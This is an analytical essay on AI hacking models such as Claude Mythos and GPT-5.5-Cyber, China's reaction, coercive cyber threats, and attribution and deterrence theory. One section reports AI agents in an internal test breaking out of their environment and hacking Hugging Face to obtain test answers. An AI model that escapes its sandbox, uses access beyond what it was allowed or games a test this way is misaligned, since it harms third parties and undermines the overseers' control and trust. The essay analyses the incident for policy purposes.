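Anthropic had left OpenAI out of Glasswing. April reports, repeated in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, put OpenAI about six months behind in building a comparable model. But GMT8Press' *AI giants compete fiercely!* reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, a month after the Mythos announcement, as a limited preview for vetted security teams. The gap was evidently smaller than six months, unless this first version was much weaker than Mythos. By late June OpenAI had made the model more capable and more willing to carry out risky requests, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it was beating Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

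GPT-5.5-Cyber was a version of a model that OpenAI must have trained too early for it to be a response to Mythos, but OpenAI could still decide within a month when to launch it and who should have it. It followed Anthropic in limiting access to trusted defenders, then sought customers whom Anthropic had not served. The Bulgarian business site Investor.bg reported that OpenAI had written to the European Commission to offer access to its most advanced model, while European authorities had still not tested Mythos. OpenAI acted like a company trying to catch a competitor, and nothing it did suggests that it felt threatened in the way a state might.

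Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) was among the authorities without access. Within four days of the announcement, its president, Claudia Plattner, already expected serious consequences from Mythos, according to *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). She based this on conversations with Anthropic's developers because her agency had not been able to run the model.

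In May she warned German lawmakers that Chinese firms such as Alibaba appeared close to having models with similar hacking ability, according to Antena 3's *China ar putea dezvolta în secret propriul "Mythos"*, a Romanian account of a Politico report. She had observed that several Chinese companies had stopped updating AI models they used to publish openly. She inferred that they might be moving development into secret, and worried that they would not share the results with trusted partners as Anthropic had.

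The inference is reasonable but weak, because a company may also stop giving its models away in order to charge for them. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 20% of such companies are hiding a strong hacking model, and that 80% of those stop publishing updates, as do 40% of the rest. Out of 1,000 companies, 160 that are hiding a model would stop, and so would 320 that are not. A company that stopped would then have a one in three chance of hiding such a model, which justifies a warning but not much more.

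Plattner spoke in a closed meeting, and Politico relied on three lawmakers who attended. Their accounts are good evidence that she gave the warning, but not evidence that it was correct, because all three were repeating what she told them. People outside the meeting cannot know how firmly she put it or whether she had intelligence she did not share.

In June, according to TechNews' *全球 AI 競爭格局重新洗牌？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, security researchers found that a new model from the Chinese developer Zhipu matched Mythos in some kinds of bug-finding. Plattner seems to have been right that Chinese developers were close, at least on part of the task. But Zhipu launched its model rather than hiding it, so the case does not support her fear of secrecy. Other companies may have behaved differently.

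### Chinese security firms in June

On 2 June Anthropic widened access to Claude Mythos Preview, inviting about 150 more organisations to join the roughly 50 initial partners. Those partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 4 June Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, argued in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026) that the concentration of such power in a few technology companies could intensify competition between states.

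On 24 June Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, told a conference that China must have its own Mythos. According to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*, he called the American model a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said it had sped up the discovery of flaws a hundredfold. 中华网's *周鸿祎：网络安全面临第二次“单向透明”，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos* (2026) reports that his main fear was a second period of "one-way transparency", which seems to mean that one side can see the other's weaknesses without exposing its own.

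Zhou had products ready for this problem, including an automated flaw-finder that 360 presents as a Chinese Mythos. It combines language models with expert knowledge and a library of known flaws, rather than relying on a single enormous model. The company claimed that the tool had found 3,432 flaws and matched Mythos. Regulators had confirmed 105 of those flaws, or about 3%. The rest may also be real, since confirmation takes time, but 360 offered nothing comparable to the British test.

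Zhou also launched an alliance to share these tools with Chinese makers of operating systems, chips and business software, and with operators of critical infrastructure. He openly presented it as an answer to Glasswing, arguing that the Americans had used Mythos to protect their own infrastructure and that China could not sit and wait. He inferred from Glasswing that the United States was securing itself first, and he responded with defence. Because he sells cyber defences, it is hard to tell how much of his alarm is marketing.

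Others thought the talk of a race was exaggerated. Axios quoted Pukar Hamal, the head of SecurityPal, who doubted that China had the chips and data to build a competitive frontier model. Axios also noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, often at lower cost. If both points were right, Chinese firms had less reason to panic about Mythos, though more reason to repair their software regardless of it.

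### Private anxiety in August

The first detailed account of Chinese officials' views came in August, in a Bloomberg report that The Business Times published as *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. Beijing planned no immediate action against American developers, but officials were drafting countermeasures in case Washington moved against Chinese ones.

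Bloomberg did not say whether its sources were officials, advisers or businesspeople, or whether the anxiety had reached China's leaders or only a few specialists. The foreign ministry referred questions elsewhere and the commerce ministry did not reply. The sources may also have had their own motive. President Xi Jinping was due to visit Washington on 24 September, and the same people told Bloomberg that China wanted a "win-win" approach to the AI talks before the visit. A government might well want its counterpart to hear that it is worried, reasonable and ready to retaliate if provoked, but an anonymous leak to that effect would be cheap talk.

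One scholar, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, spoke under his own name. He linked the concern about Anthropic to a broader fear, independent of Mythos's ability to find flaws, that American AI companies collect customers' data and could share it with the US government or military.

Chinese officials also had some evidence against treating Anthropic as an arm of the US government. The Business Times noted that the government had banned its agencies from using the company's technology after a dispute over safeguards on military use, and that Anthropic was fighting the ban in court. In June the government ordered the company to obtain licences before supplying its newer Mythos 5 to any foreign entity, which led Anthropic to disable the model for a time. An observer could conclude that Anthropic did not do everything the government asked, but also that the government could decide who received the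 model.

### Chen Yixin's article

On 13 September Chen published an article on AI in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Unlike the August report, this was an official statement under a minister's name. The Chinese text in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) lists six risks, starting with the threat to China's political security from AI-generated rumours and propaganda. The second is hacking, where Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. He described them as signs of a new phase in which machines find flaws on an industrial scale and fight one another.

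Chen then wrote that "some countries and organisations" could now find flaws in bulk and link them into complete attacks, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not name the United States among them. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and did not mention China's own hacking operations. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, likewise found no example of an attack in Chen's article. Chen inferred a danger from the models' capability but stated no conclusion about what Anthropic or Washington intended.

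China's minister of state security proposed domestic measures of the kind deterrence theory calls denial. They included better early warning, a platform for supervising AI safety, prompt repair of flaws and regular guidance for companies and government departments, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中國國安部長：AI有影響中國政治安全及洩密風險*.

Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, read Chen's article as a message to Washington. In 世界新聞網's *紐時：中國情報首長示警AI威脅中共執政 川習會前設談判紅線*, a summary of a New York Times report, he argues that Beijing was making clear before the summit that it would not compromise on data control or regime security. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution was more struck by the breadth of the warning. Chinese regulators had previously warned about particular tools or flaws, whereas Chen surveyed the whole range of dangers.

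Gao may be right about Beijing's priorities, but the date is poor evidence for his reading. Chen had published in the same journal in September 2025, when he accused certain countries of suppressing China's cyber industry (Jiang, 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*). He had warned there about AI and infrastructure even earlier (Liu, *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*). The 2026 article also appeared the day before China's National Cybersecurity Week opened, when a piece by the security minister would be welcome with or without a summit. Chen also didn't specify what act was forbidden or what the consequence would be, so American officials could not have known what would cross the line.

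### The model or the refusal of access

Beijing's alarm might have come from how well the model finds flaws, no matter who could use it, or mainly from Anthropic's refusal to let China use it.

The timing suggests that the model itself alarmed officials, not just Anthropic's refusal of access. Anthropic had already blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, so if refusal alone were enough, officials should have been alarmed then. But that ban was easy to get around. ChinaTalk found Chinese social media full of posts about Claude, and Martin describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, that used Claude to find unknown flaws in a major security product. Mythos Preview was available only to organisations that Anthropic had picked, so the 2026 refusal probably had more effect.

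Chen's article gives some support to both explanations. He named Mythos when writing about hacking. Under a separate heading, he complained about access, objecting to export controls, blacklists and "closed-source ecosystems" without naming Mythos. But GPT-5.5-Cyber was also a restricted model, so his examples don't show whether an equally capable model on open sale would have worried him less.

His third risk, that Chinese users feed sensitive information into foreign AI products, is harder to reconcile with a simple wish for access. Checking a Chinese power company's software with Mythos would mean exposing that software to a model run by an American company. A minister with Chen's views would hardly welcome this, although his experts might still like to study the model.

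Access to the model evidently does not remove worry about it. Britain had access, and its institute still called investment in cyber defence vital. German officials, who had none, were alarmed by the model before the lack of access became a grievance in Europe. Both countries are only a rough comparison for China, because they are American allies and have much less reason to fear that Washington would use such a model against them.

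Most likely, the model caused the alarm and the refusal made it worse. Zhou's one-way transparency requires both a tool that exposes hidden flaws and a rival with sole access to it. Chinese users of Linux benefit from Glasswing's repairs as soon as they install the updates. But nobody in Glasswing has an obvious reason to repair operating systems and business software used only in China, and Zhou recruited the makers of such products for his alliance.

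If this is right, Anthropic could not have reassured Beijing simply by opening access. Chinese defenders could have repaired more of their own software, but Chinese hackers would have gained the same tool, and American officials would have had a new reason for alarm. Offering access would also have been the cleanest way to test the two explanations, but Anthropic was unlikely to offer it to a government it had just named as a sponsor of cyberattacks.

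## When a threat to misuse a capability is believed

A threat differs from a demonstration because the sender says it will use a capability unless the target does something or refrains from doing it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, for example, it demanded nothing of Beijing. The target of a threat must judge whether the sender could carry it out, whether the sender would do so, and whether giving in would end the matter.

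### Deterrent and compellent threats

Suppose a government has secret access to a rival's power grid. It could threaten to cut the power if the rival blockades its ports, or to cut it unless the rival closes its AI laboratory by Friday. In Schelling's terms, the first threat is deterrent and the second is compellent. Both use the same capability and threaten the same punishment, but the second demand is much harder to enforce.

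Giving in to a threat is more visible when the threat demands an action than when it demands restraint. A government deterred from blockading a port can say that it never planned to, but if it closes a laboratory on a rival's orders, its voters can see that it gave in, and so can other states that might make similar threats.

A deadline puts pressure on the sender of a threat as well as its target. If the sender demands that a laboratory close by Friday and it stays open, the sender must either start a conflict or show that it was bluffing.

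Even a target willing to close the laboratory has to consider that the sender would still have access to the grid and could demand the rival's chips the following week. The sender is therefore more likely to succeed if it asks for something small, in private, and can show that it will not ask again.

### The cyber commitment problem

A threat to hack somebody faces a further obstacle, whatever the demand, because any proof that convinces the target also shows it which flaw to repair. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) call this the cyber commitment problem in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*. It is a severe form of the dilemma that Green and Long describe.

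The same problem exists in a milder form for other weapons. Japan could not use its plan to attack Pearl Harbor as a threat, because the United States could not credibly promise to leave its fleet in place after the warning. At the other extreme, the Soviet Union could parade nuclear missiles through Red Square without making them much less effective, since no defence could reliably stop them all.

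Gartzke and Lindsay point to Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. It took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that hacking is better for "winning than warning". Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) see the same difficulty in threats of retaliation, because an attacker is unlikely to know what its victim could do in return.

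Threats to use a cyber capability can work in some cases. Criminals who lock a victim's computers and demand a ransom often succeed if they charge less than it would cost to investigate or reinstall everything. A state that has hidden something in hardware its rival cannot reach quickly has time to reveal this and make a demand. A state can also threaten something other than hacking. American policy has been to promise a response to cyber-attacks "at a time and place of our choosing", and the country's armed forces make that promise more credible.

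An article in War on the Rocks proposes selective disclosure as another solution. Its success depends on how quickly the disclosed proof convinces the target and how quickly it weakens the threat.

### A threat based on ten flaws

The numbers in this example are invented. A sender claims to know of ten previously unknown flaws in a rival's power network, each of which would let it do $10 million of damage. The rival thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the claim is true. If it is false, the sender is bluffing and knows of no such flaws.

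The sender reveals the flaws one at a time, and the rival repairs each immediately. A genuine sender can always produce the next flaw, while a bluffer has to buy it and succeeds half the time. After k flaws, by Bayes' rule, the probability that the sender is genuine is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ᵏ). Multiplying this by the damage a genuine sender could still do gives the expected damage if the rival refuses and the sender attacks.

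| Flaws shown | Probability that the sender is genuine | Damage still possible | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | $100 million | $20 million |
| 2 | 0.50 | $80 million | $40 million |
| 4 | 0.80 | $60 million | $48 million |
| 6 | 0.94 | $40 million | $38 million |
| 8 | 0.98 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 10 | 1.00 | $0 | $0 |

Because the rival doubts the claim, the first few disclosures strengthen the threat, which peaks at $48 million after four. If the rival had believed the claim from the start, each disclosure would have weakened the threat by $10 million. Selective disclosure can therefore support modest demands. The sender could extract a concession that costs the rival $45 million, but never one that costs $60 million, although the sender began with the means to do $100 million of damage.

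The table assumes that a genuine sender would certainly attack. If the rival thinks the chance of that is only 50%, every figure in the last column halves. Showing the rival more flaws cannot correct this, because a flaw proves that the sender could attack, not that it would.

The sender could hand over the remaining flaws it knows about once the rival gives in, to show that it will make no further demands. But the rival can't tell whether the sender has kept some back, because it has no way to count how many the sender had.

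### A model that keeps finding flaws

Now suppose the sender has an AI model that finds a new flaw for every one the sender reveals. The possible damage stays at $100 million, so the expected damage rises to $80 million after four disclosures and almost $100 million after ten. The commitment problem seems to disappear because the sender reveals individual flaws but keeps the model that finds them.

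Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, give a reason to take this possibility seriously. When it is easy to check whether an attempt has worked, AI can make a huge number of attempts and needs only one success. They estimate that generating and testing a thousand new algorithms for factorisation, a problem central to code-breaking, would cost a few hundred dollars, though this does not mean that any of the algorithms would succeed. Attempts to find software flaws are also easy to check, since a tester can often see at once that a program has crashed.

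However, the rival can use a similar model on its own software and will probably find many of the same flaws. The sender's first disclosure gives it a good reason to start looking, and it has designs and source code that an outsider may lack. If its model finds and repairs 80% of the flaws the sender's model can find, the possible damage falls to $20 million, and the threat can never be worth more than that.

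Pruet and colleagues argue more broadly that a good enough AI could discover technical secrets without stealing them. Britain's signals-intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography, now used to secure internet traffic, and kept it secret for years before others described it openly. If AI shortens the time before others discover such secrets, a stock of hidden flaws will lose its value sooner.

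Finding new software flaws regularly does not guarantee an attacker a regular supply of threats. A flaw in a web browser, for example, does not let its finder shut down a power station. The attacker still has to reach something the target values before the defenders notice.

The outcome probably depends more on how fast the target can make repairs than on how fast either side can find flaws. A software company that updates its product every week is much harder to threaten this way than an electricity company with twenty-year-old control equipment that it can't switch off. A state with a leading model may therefore largely escape the commitment problem when it threatens a state without one. Between two states with similar models, the problem remains for most targets, but each may still be able to threaten the other's oldest systems.

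### Tacit threats and threats that leave something to chance

In a tacit threat, the target infers a demand that nobody has stated. Suppose two states are arguing over an island, and engineers in one find the other's software in the control system of a major port. Their government may conclude that the other state will shut down the port if they send ships to the island.

Silence helps both sides, because the sender has set no deadline that could expose a bluff and the target can keep its ships at home without seeming to obey anyone. But once the engineers remove the software, the threat rests only on the suspicion that there is more. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States probably gained some deterrence of this kind when the public learned about Stuxnet and when Edward Snowden leaked details of its surveillance. The US government had wanted neither disclosure, because both revealed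 its methods.

When a threat is tacit, the target also has to infer the demand. It may miss the demand entirely, or see one in software installed only for spying. Chinese officials who saw Mythos as a potential weapon could have inferred a demand from its launch, although Anthropic had made none.

Some threats are too destructive for anyone to believe the sender would carry them out on purpose. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the sender creates a risk of disaster that it does not fully control. Suppose a disaster would cost each side $1 billion, and the disputed prize is worth $30 million to the sender and $20 million to the target. A 2.5% risk of disaster then has an expected cost of $25 million for each side, which the sender can accept and the target should not.

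A government could make such a threat by releasing AI agents into a rival's networks and saying truthfully that it could not guarantee where they would stop. The calculation works only if both sides have a fair idea of the risk. If the real risk of a $1 billion loss were 25%, the sender would have accepted an expected loss of $250 million for a prize worth $30 million.

Secret hacking can make these contests more dangerous. Gartzke and Lindsay consider a state that has covertly disabled part of a rival's nuclear command system. The state has a reason to press on in a crisis, but it can't explain why without losing its advantage. The rival might compromise if it knew, but instead it keeps raising the stakes, relying on a deterrent that no longer works. Gartzke and Lindsay's argument is theoretical, and they do not claim that such a crisis has occurred.

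### Who could threaten misuse

A threat to misuse a capability is most plausible when it comes from a state. A state can protect its hackers from foreign courts, endure some retaliation and back the threat with other forces. It may also have several unrelated means of attack, so it can reveal one and keep the rest. Generous and colleagues favour preparing a wide range of these to preserve American deterrence, but warn that this could start an arms race.

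Targets would rarely believe an established AI company that threatened to misuse a capability. Its offices, bank accounts and named executives are all within reach of a court. Its engineers might refuse to take part or call the police, its customers would leave, and its host government could shut it down. The target knows that the company would lose far more than it could hope to extort. A company can credibly make ordinary commercial threats, such as withdrawing its service.

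State direction removes some of these obstacles, because a government can order the attack and promise the developer protection at home. But the developer would still lose its foreign customers, and the government would have to decide whether to admit its role. If the government hides its role, the target may not know whose demands to meet. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, calls the attribution problem exaggerated. One reason to agree is that anyone who wants a concession has to make clear what it is, and usually only a few parties would want it.

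Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers set during training that let anyone with enough computing power run the model, can threaten to publish them. This threat avoids the cyber commitment problem because the thief can send a sample as proof, and the developer can't repair the theft as it would a software flaw. But the thief will have difficulty assuring the developer that paying will prevent publication, because the thief can keep a copy.

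A thief who threatened to attack with the model would be less convincing, because having the model does not prove the skill to use it. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues saw no sign that AI let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival. They added that this might reflect only the technology of the time. Models have improved considerably since.

### Data centres in the Iran war

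Iran threatened and struck data centres during its 2026 war with the United States and Israel. Its threats were to attack the buildings that run AI and other online services, rather than to misuse a model, so it did not face the cyber commitment problem.

Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that another had landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Later in March, after these strikes, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards listed sites belonging to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others as "Iran's new targets", as The New Republic's *Iran to Target Tech Companies Like Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reported. Liu and Eadicicco (2026), in *Trump helped build the Middle East’s AI ambitions*,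 describe further disruption at Amazon's Bahrain data centres that month.

EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) adds that a second Amazon site in Bahrain was damaged in April. By September, Amazon had still not restored its services in Bahrain and parts of the Emirates, and had given up on recovering data that its Bahrain customers had not moved in time. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) traces that claim to the Revolutionary Guards and Iranian state-linked media, so the strike should not be treated as confirmed.

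A data centre is huge and hard to hide, and guards and fences don't protect it from drones. Iran could therefore prove its threat by hitting one site while the others remained exposed. The owners' remedies are slow and expensive. The Emirates, for example, are considering spreading a planned AI campus across the country.

Even so, the threats had not driven investors away by October. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued, despite much higher insurance costs. Ma noted in *Data centers under fire test Gulf sovereign AI ambitions* that the March strikes had affected only three of the Gulf's 233 data centres. He called the region's AI plans "remarkably fireproof", which looks too generous now that some of Amazon's customers have permanently lost their data.

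In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, told governments and companies in the region to give no money, land or energy to AI firms "aiding invasions". This is a compellent threat to governments that already host such firms, because they would have to break publicly with their American partners to comply. They also could not know how much they would have to do, since Iran decides what counts as aiding an invasion.

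In November, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, made a deterrent threat that Iran could attack American-linked data centres in the region if Washington ordered new strikes (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). Iran's record makes such an attack believable. Rezaei's prediction of an American economic crisis worse than that of 1929 is much less believable, since months of disruption at Amazon's sites had caused no such crisis.

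It is also unclear what would trigger the attack. IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'* reports that American forces had continued occasional strikes on Iranian targets, which Washington called limited or defensive. Rezaei evidently meant something larger, but American officials would have to guess how much larger. President Trump had said earlier that month that a return to war was "highly unlikely", so if he holds back, it will be hard to attribute much of his restraint to the threat.

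## Finding out who attacked, and whether they meant to

Iran openly threatened the Gulf's data centres in 2026, so nobody had to work out who was making the threats. But intruders in computer networks usually don't identify themselves, and victims have to trace them from the evidence they leave. Attribution means finding out who carried out an act, on whose orders and for what purpose.

### Machines, organisations and orders

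An investigator has to answer three questions: which machines the attack came from, which organisation controlled them, and who, if anyone, ordered it. A correct answer to one can still lead to a wrong answer to the next.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes a case from 1998, when the US Department of Defense discovered that somebody was taking sensitive data from military computers. Washington was preparing for possible action against Iraq at the time. The attacks came from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The US government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

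The hardest part is usually establishing whether the attackers were acting on orders. The University of Michigan's *When Foreign Hackers Strike, When Should We Retaliate?* explains that investigators can often trace the area an attack came from, but find it much harder to tell whether the hackers were acting for their country. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Estonia, whose internet infrastructure was attacked in 2007. Russia was the first suspect and denied responsibility, and the only person to pay a fine was an Estonian citizen of Russian ethnicity. Even an attack traced to a military base may have been carried out by someone acting without permission.

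Attackers also plant false evidence. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. A victim with good evidence may be unwilling to show it, because doing so would reveal how the victim watches its rivals. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, outside experts were sceptical until the FBI released more of what it knew.

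### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, an intruder broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The company announced this on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its logs held more than 17,000 events, which indicated that a system of AI agents had run the whole campaign, apparently using software designed for security research. But the company did not know at the time which model powered the agents, and it named no organisation. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

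Hugging Face said the model behind the breach might have been a commercial one whose safety limits somebody had defeated, or a freely available one without such limits. Both possibilities imply that a person meant to attack, which was a natural assumption at the time. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as a shift from hacking with AI's help to operations led by AI, but still referred to "the attacker's agents".

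Hugging Face wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse the logs, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from somebody planning one. So the company used an open model on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would normally have taken.

According to a technical report that OpenAI published later, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. OpenAI linked the activity to a hacking test that its agents were taking, but still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

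The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found credentials for Hugging Face accounts among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test.

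The two companies had collected the matching traces separately, so there was little doubt about which machines and organisation the attack came from. The traces could not show whether anybody at OpenAI had ordered it. The best evidence on that question is what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and went to get them. Those answers would have been of little use to a spy or a thief. Fortune (2026) also quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's own review, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

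A suspicious government could reply that most of the evidence about OpenAI's intentions came from OpenAI. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had requested it and asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The analysis is therefore better evidence of what the agents did that week than of what the company knew beforehand. Still, a firm that had ordered a break-in would be unlikely to telephone the victim, admit it the next day and let outsiders study the records.

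### An attack that nobody ordered

Investigators of a serious intrusion have usually had to decide whether a state, a criminal group or, less often, a rival firm was responsible. Autonomous agents add the possibility that nobody ordered the attack. In one incident, the machines and the agents were both OpenAI's, but the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

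Generous and colleagues had warned in November 2025 that a rogue AI could become a new kind of threat actor, one that might be impossible to deter or threaten. They said defence planners overlook this possibility because planners think about people, whether in governments or outside them. OpenAI's agents had not fully escaped human control, since the company was able to stop the tests and lock the main model away. A threat of retaliation would probably not have influenced the agents in July, but it could have influenced the company that ran them.

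An attack that nobody ordered can also result from anything between bad luck and gross carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Those signs don't make the attack deliberate, but they make it harder for OpenAI to call it unforeseeable. A court would treat a deliberate attack and a careless one as different offences, and a government deciding how to respond to a foreign developer should too.

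### How sure a victim must be before retaliating

A victim can rarely be certain about all of this, so it needs a rule for acting under doubt. Let b be the benefit of punishing the culprit, c the cost of punishing an innocent party, and p the probability that the suspect is guilty. If doing nothing is worth zero, the expected value of retaliating is:

p × b − (1 − p) × c

Retaliation is worthwhile only if this is above zero, which requires:

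p > c ÷ (b + c)

The numbers in this section's examples are invented unless they come from a named model. If b is 1 and c is 2, the bar is two thirds. A government that is 60% sure of its suspect should expect to lose 0.2 by retaliating, and one that is 70% sure should expect to gain 0.1. If hitting the wrong country might start a war, c could be 19, and the bar would rise to 95%. A milder response lowers c and therefore the bar, which is one reason the wider choice of response matters.

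The probability of guilt has to cover all three questions. Suppose analysts are 95% sure which machines an attack came from. If they are right about that, they are 90% sure that a rival's security service controlled the machines, and if they are right about that too, they are 90% sure that its leaders ordered the attack. Multiplying the three gives 77%, which is above the two-thirds bar. If the analysts then realise that the service runs AI agents that might have acted without orders, and lower the last figure to 75%, the product falls to 64%. That is below the bar, so the government should hold back.

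The government could still punish the service for carelessness, because that charge doesn't depend on whether anyone ordered the attack. The analysts are 86% sure that they have correctly identified both the machines and the organisation. But the punishment would have to fit the lesser charge, and the government would have to explain what it was punishing. Otherwise, the rival would take the punishment as retaliation for an attack it had not ordered.

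### How one suspect shelters another

The rule treats the probability of guilt as given. Baliga and colleagues studied what happens when suspects know the rule and adjust to it.

In one model, a defender faces several potential attackers, at most one of which has an opportunity to attack at any given time. The defender receives a signal, which is everything it can observe about a possible attack, including the servers, the targets and the style of the code. The signal can mislead the defender in three ways. A false alarm suggests an attack when there was none, as in 2018, when the Democratic National Committee reported a Russian attempt on its voter database that was really a test commissioned by the party's Michigan branch. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack, as Iran did when it spent more than a year blaming the damage from Stuxnet on faulty parts, bad engineering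 or domestic saboteurs. In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong attacker, as the Americans did with Iraq in 1998.

The defender gains y by retaliating against the culprit and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent party, so it retaliates if the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − y. This is the rule above in different notation, and a y of one third gives the same threshold of two thirds. An attacker strikes if its gain exceeds the extra retaliation it expects from striking. Only the extra retaliation counts, because the defender might punish it by mistake even if it did nothing.

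Suppose two states, Red and Blue, attack equally often. Blue's attacks look like Blue's work 80% of the time, and Red's look like Blue's work 20% of the time. When an attack looks like Blue's, there is an 80% chance that Blue did it, so a defender that requires two-thirds confidence retaliates against Blue. If Red then attacks three times as often, more of the attacks that look like Blue's come from Red. For an attack with the same traces as before, the chance that Blue did it falls to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 3 × 0.2), or 57%, and the defender no longer retaliates against Blue.

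Blue can now attack more often too, but if it increases its attacks by more than half, its probability of guilt passes two thirds again and the defender has reason to retaliate. Baliga and colleagues prove that these adjustments lead to a single equilibrium, a set of strategies that nobody gains by changing alone. If any one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them attack at least as often as before in the new equilibrium.

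They also show that an attacker who can imitate others will tend to imitate a suspect that is aggressive, easy to detect and easy to identify. Besides the Olympic case, they cite Russian hackers who used Iranian tools in the Middle East. The same logic may help China, because a victim that traces an attack to Chinese computers has to consider that someone else may have used them because everyone suspects China. This doubt also makes it easier for Chinese hackers to deny their own attacks.

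A government therefore cannot deter its rivals one at a time. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky argue in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* that an American focus on China and Russia tempts other adversaries to attack more. In their formal model, those additional attacks in turn make China and Russia less suspect.

Baliga and colleagues do not model accidents, but their arithmetic also applies if Red is a careless developer rather than a state. If AI agents often stray into other people's networks, a victim will suspect an accident more readily, and a state can send its own agents with less fear of retaliation. It could even have them search for the answers to a well-known test, so that they look like stray agents. A developer that prevents such accidents would also help deter deliberate attacks, because each accident makes it easier for an attacker to pass off an intrusion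 as another one.

### When better evidence weakens deterrence

In the model, better attribution often deters more attacks, but governments tend to assume it always does. Reducing false alarms helps, because each remaining alarm is then better evidence of a real attack. Detecting more attacks helps if the defender can identify who carried out the newly detected ones, or if better detection doesn't change its ability to identify attackers.

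A defender may deter future attacks better if it misses an attack than if it detects one but cannot identify the attacker. After 1998, American officials had reason to doubt that they could tell Iraqi hackers from teenagers, and might have hesitated to respond to a real Iraqi attack. They would not have had that doubt if they had never detected the teenagers. But a victim that misses an intrusion also fails to repair the flaw that let the intruder in.

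Better detection can backfire when it makes identification worse. In a hypothetical example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, look Israeli or look Saudi. In equilibrium Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes half.

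Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. Iran can no longer be certain that attacks that look Saudi are Saudi, so it stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia therefore attacks more. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so Iran also becomes less sure who launched the attacks that look Israeli, and it stops retaliating altogether. Israel and Saudi Arabia end up attacking at every opportunity, although Iran detects more attacks than before.

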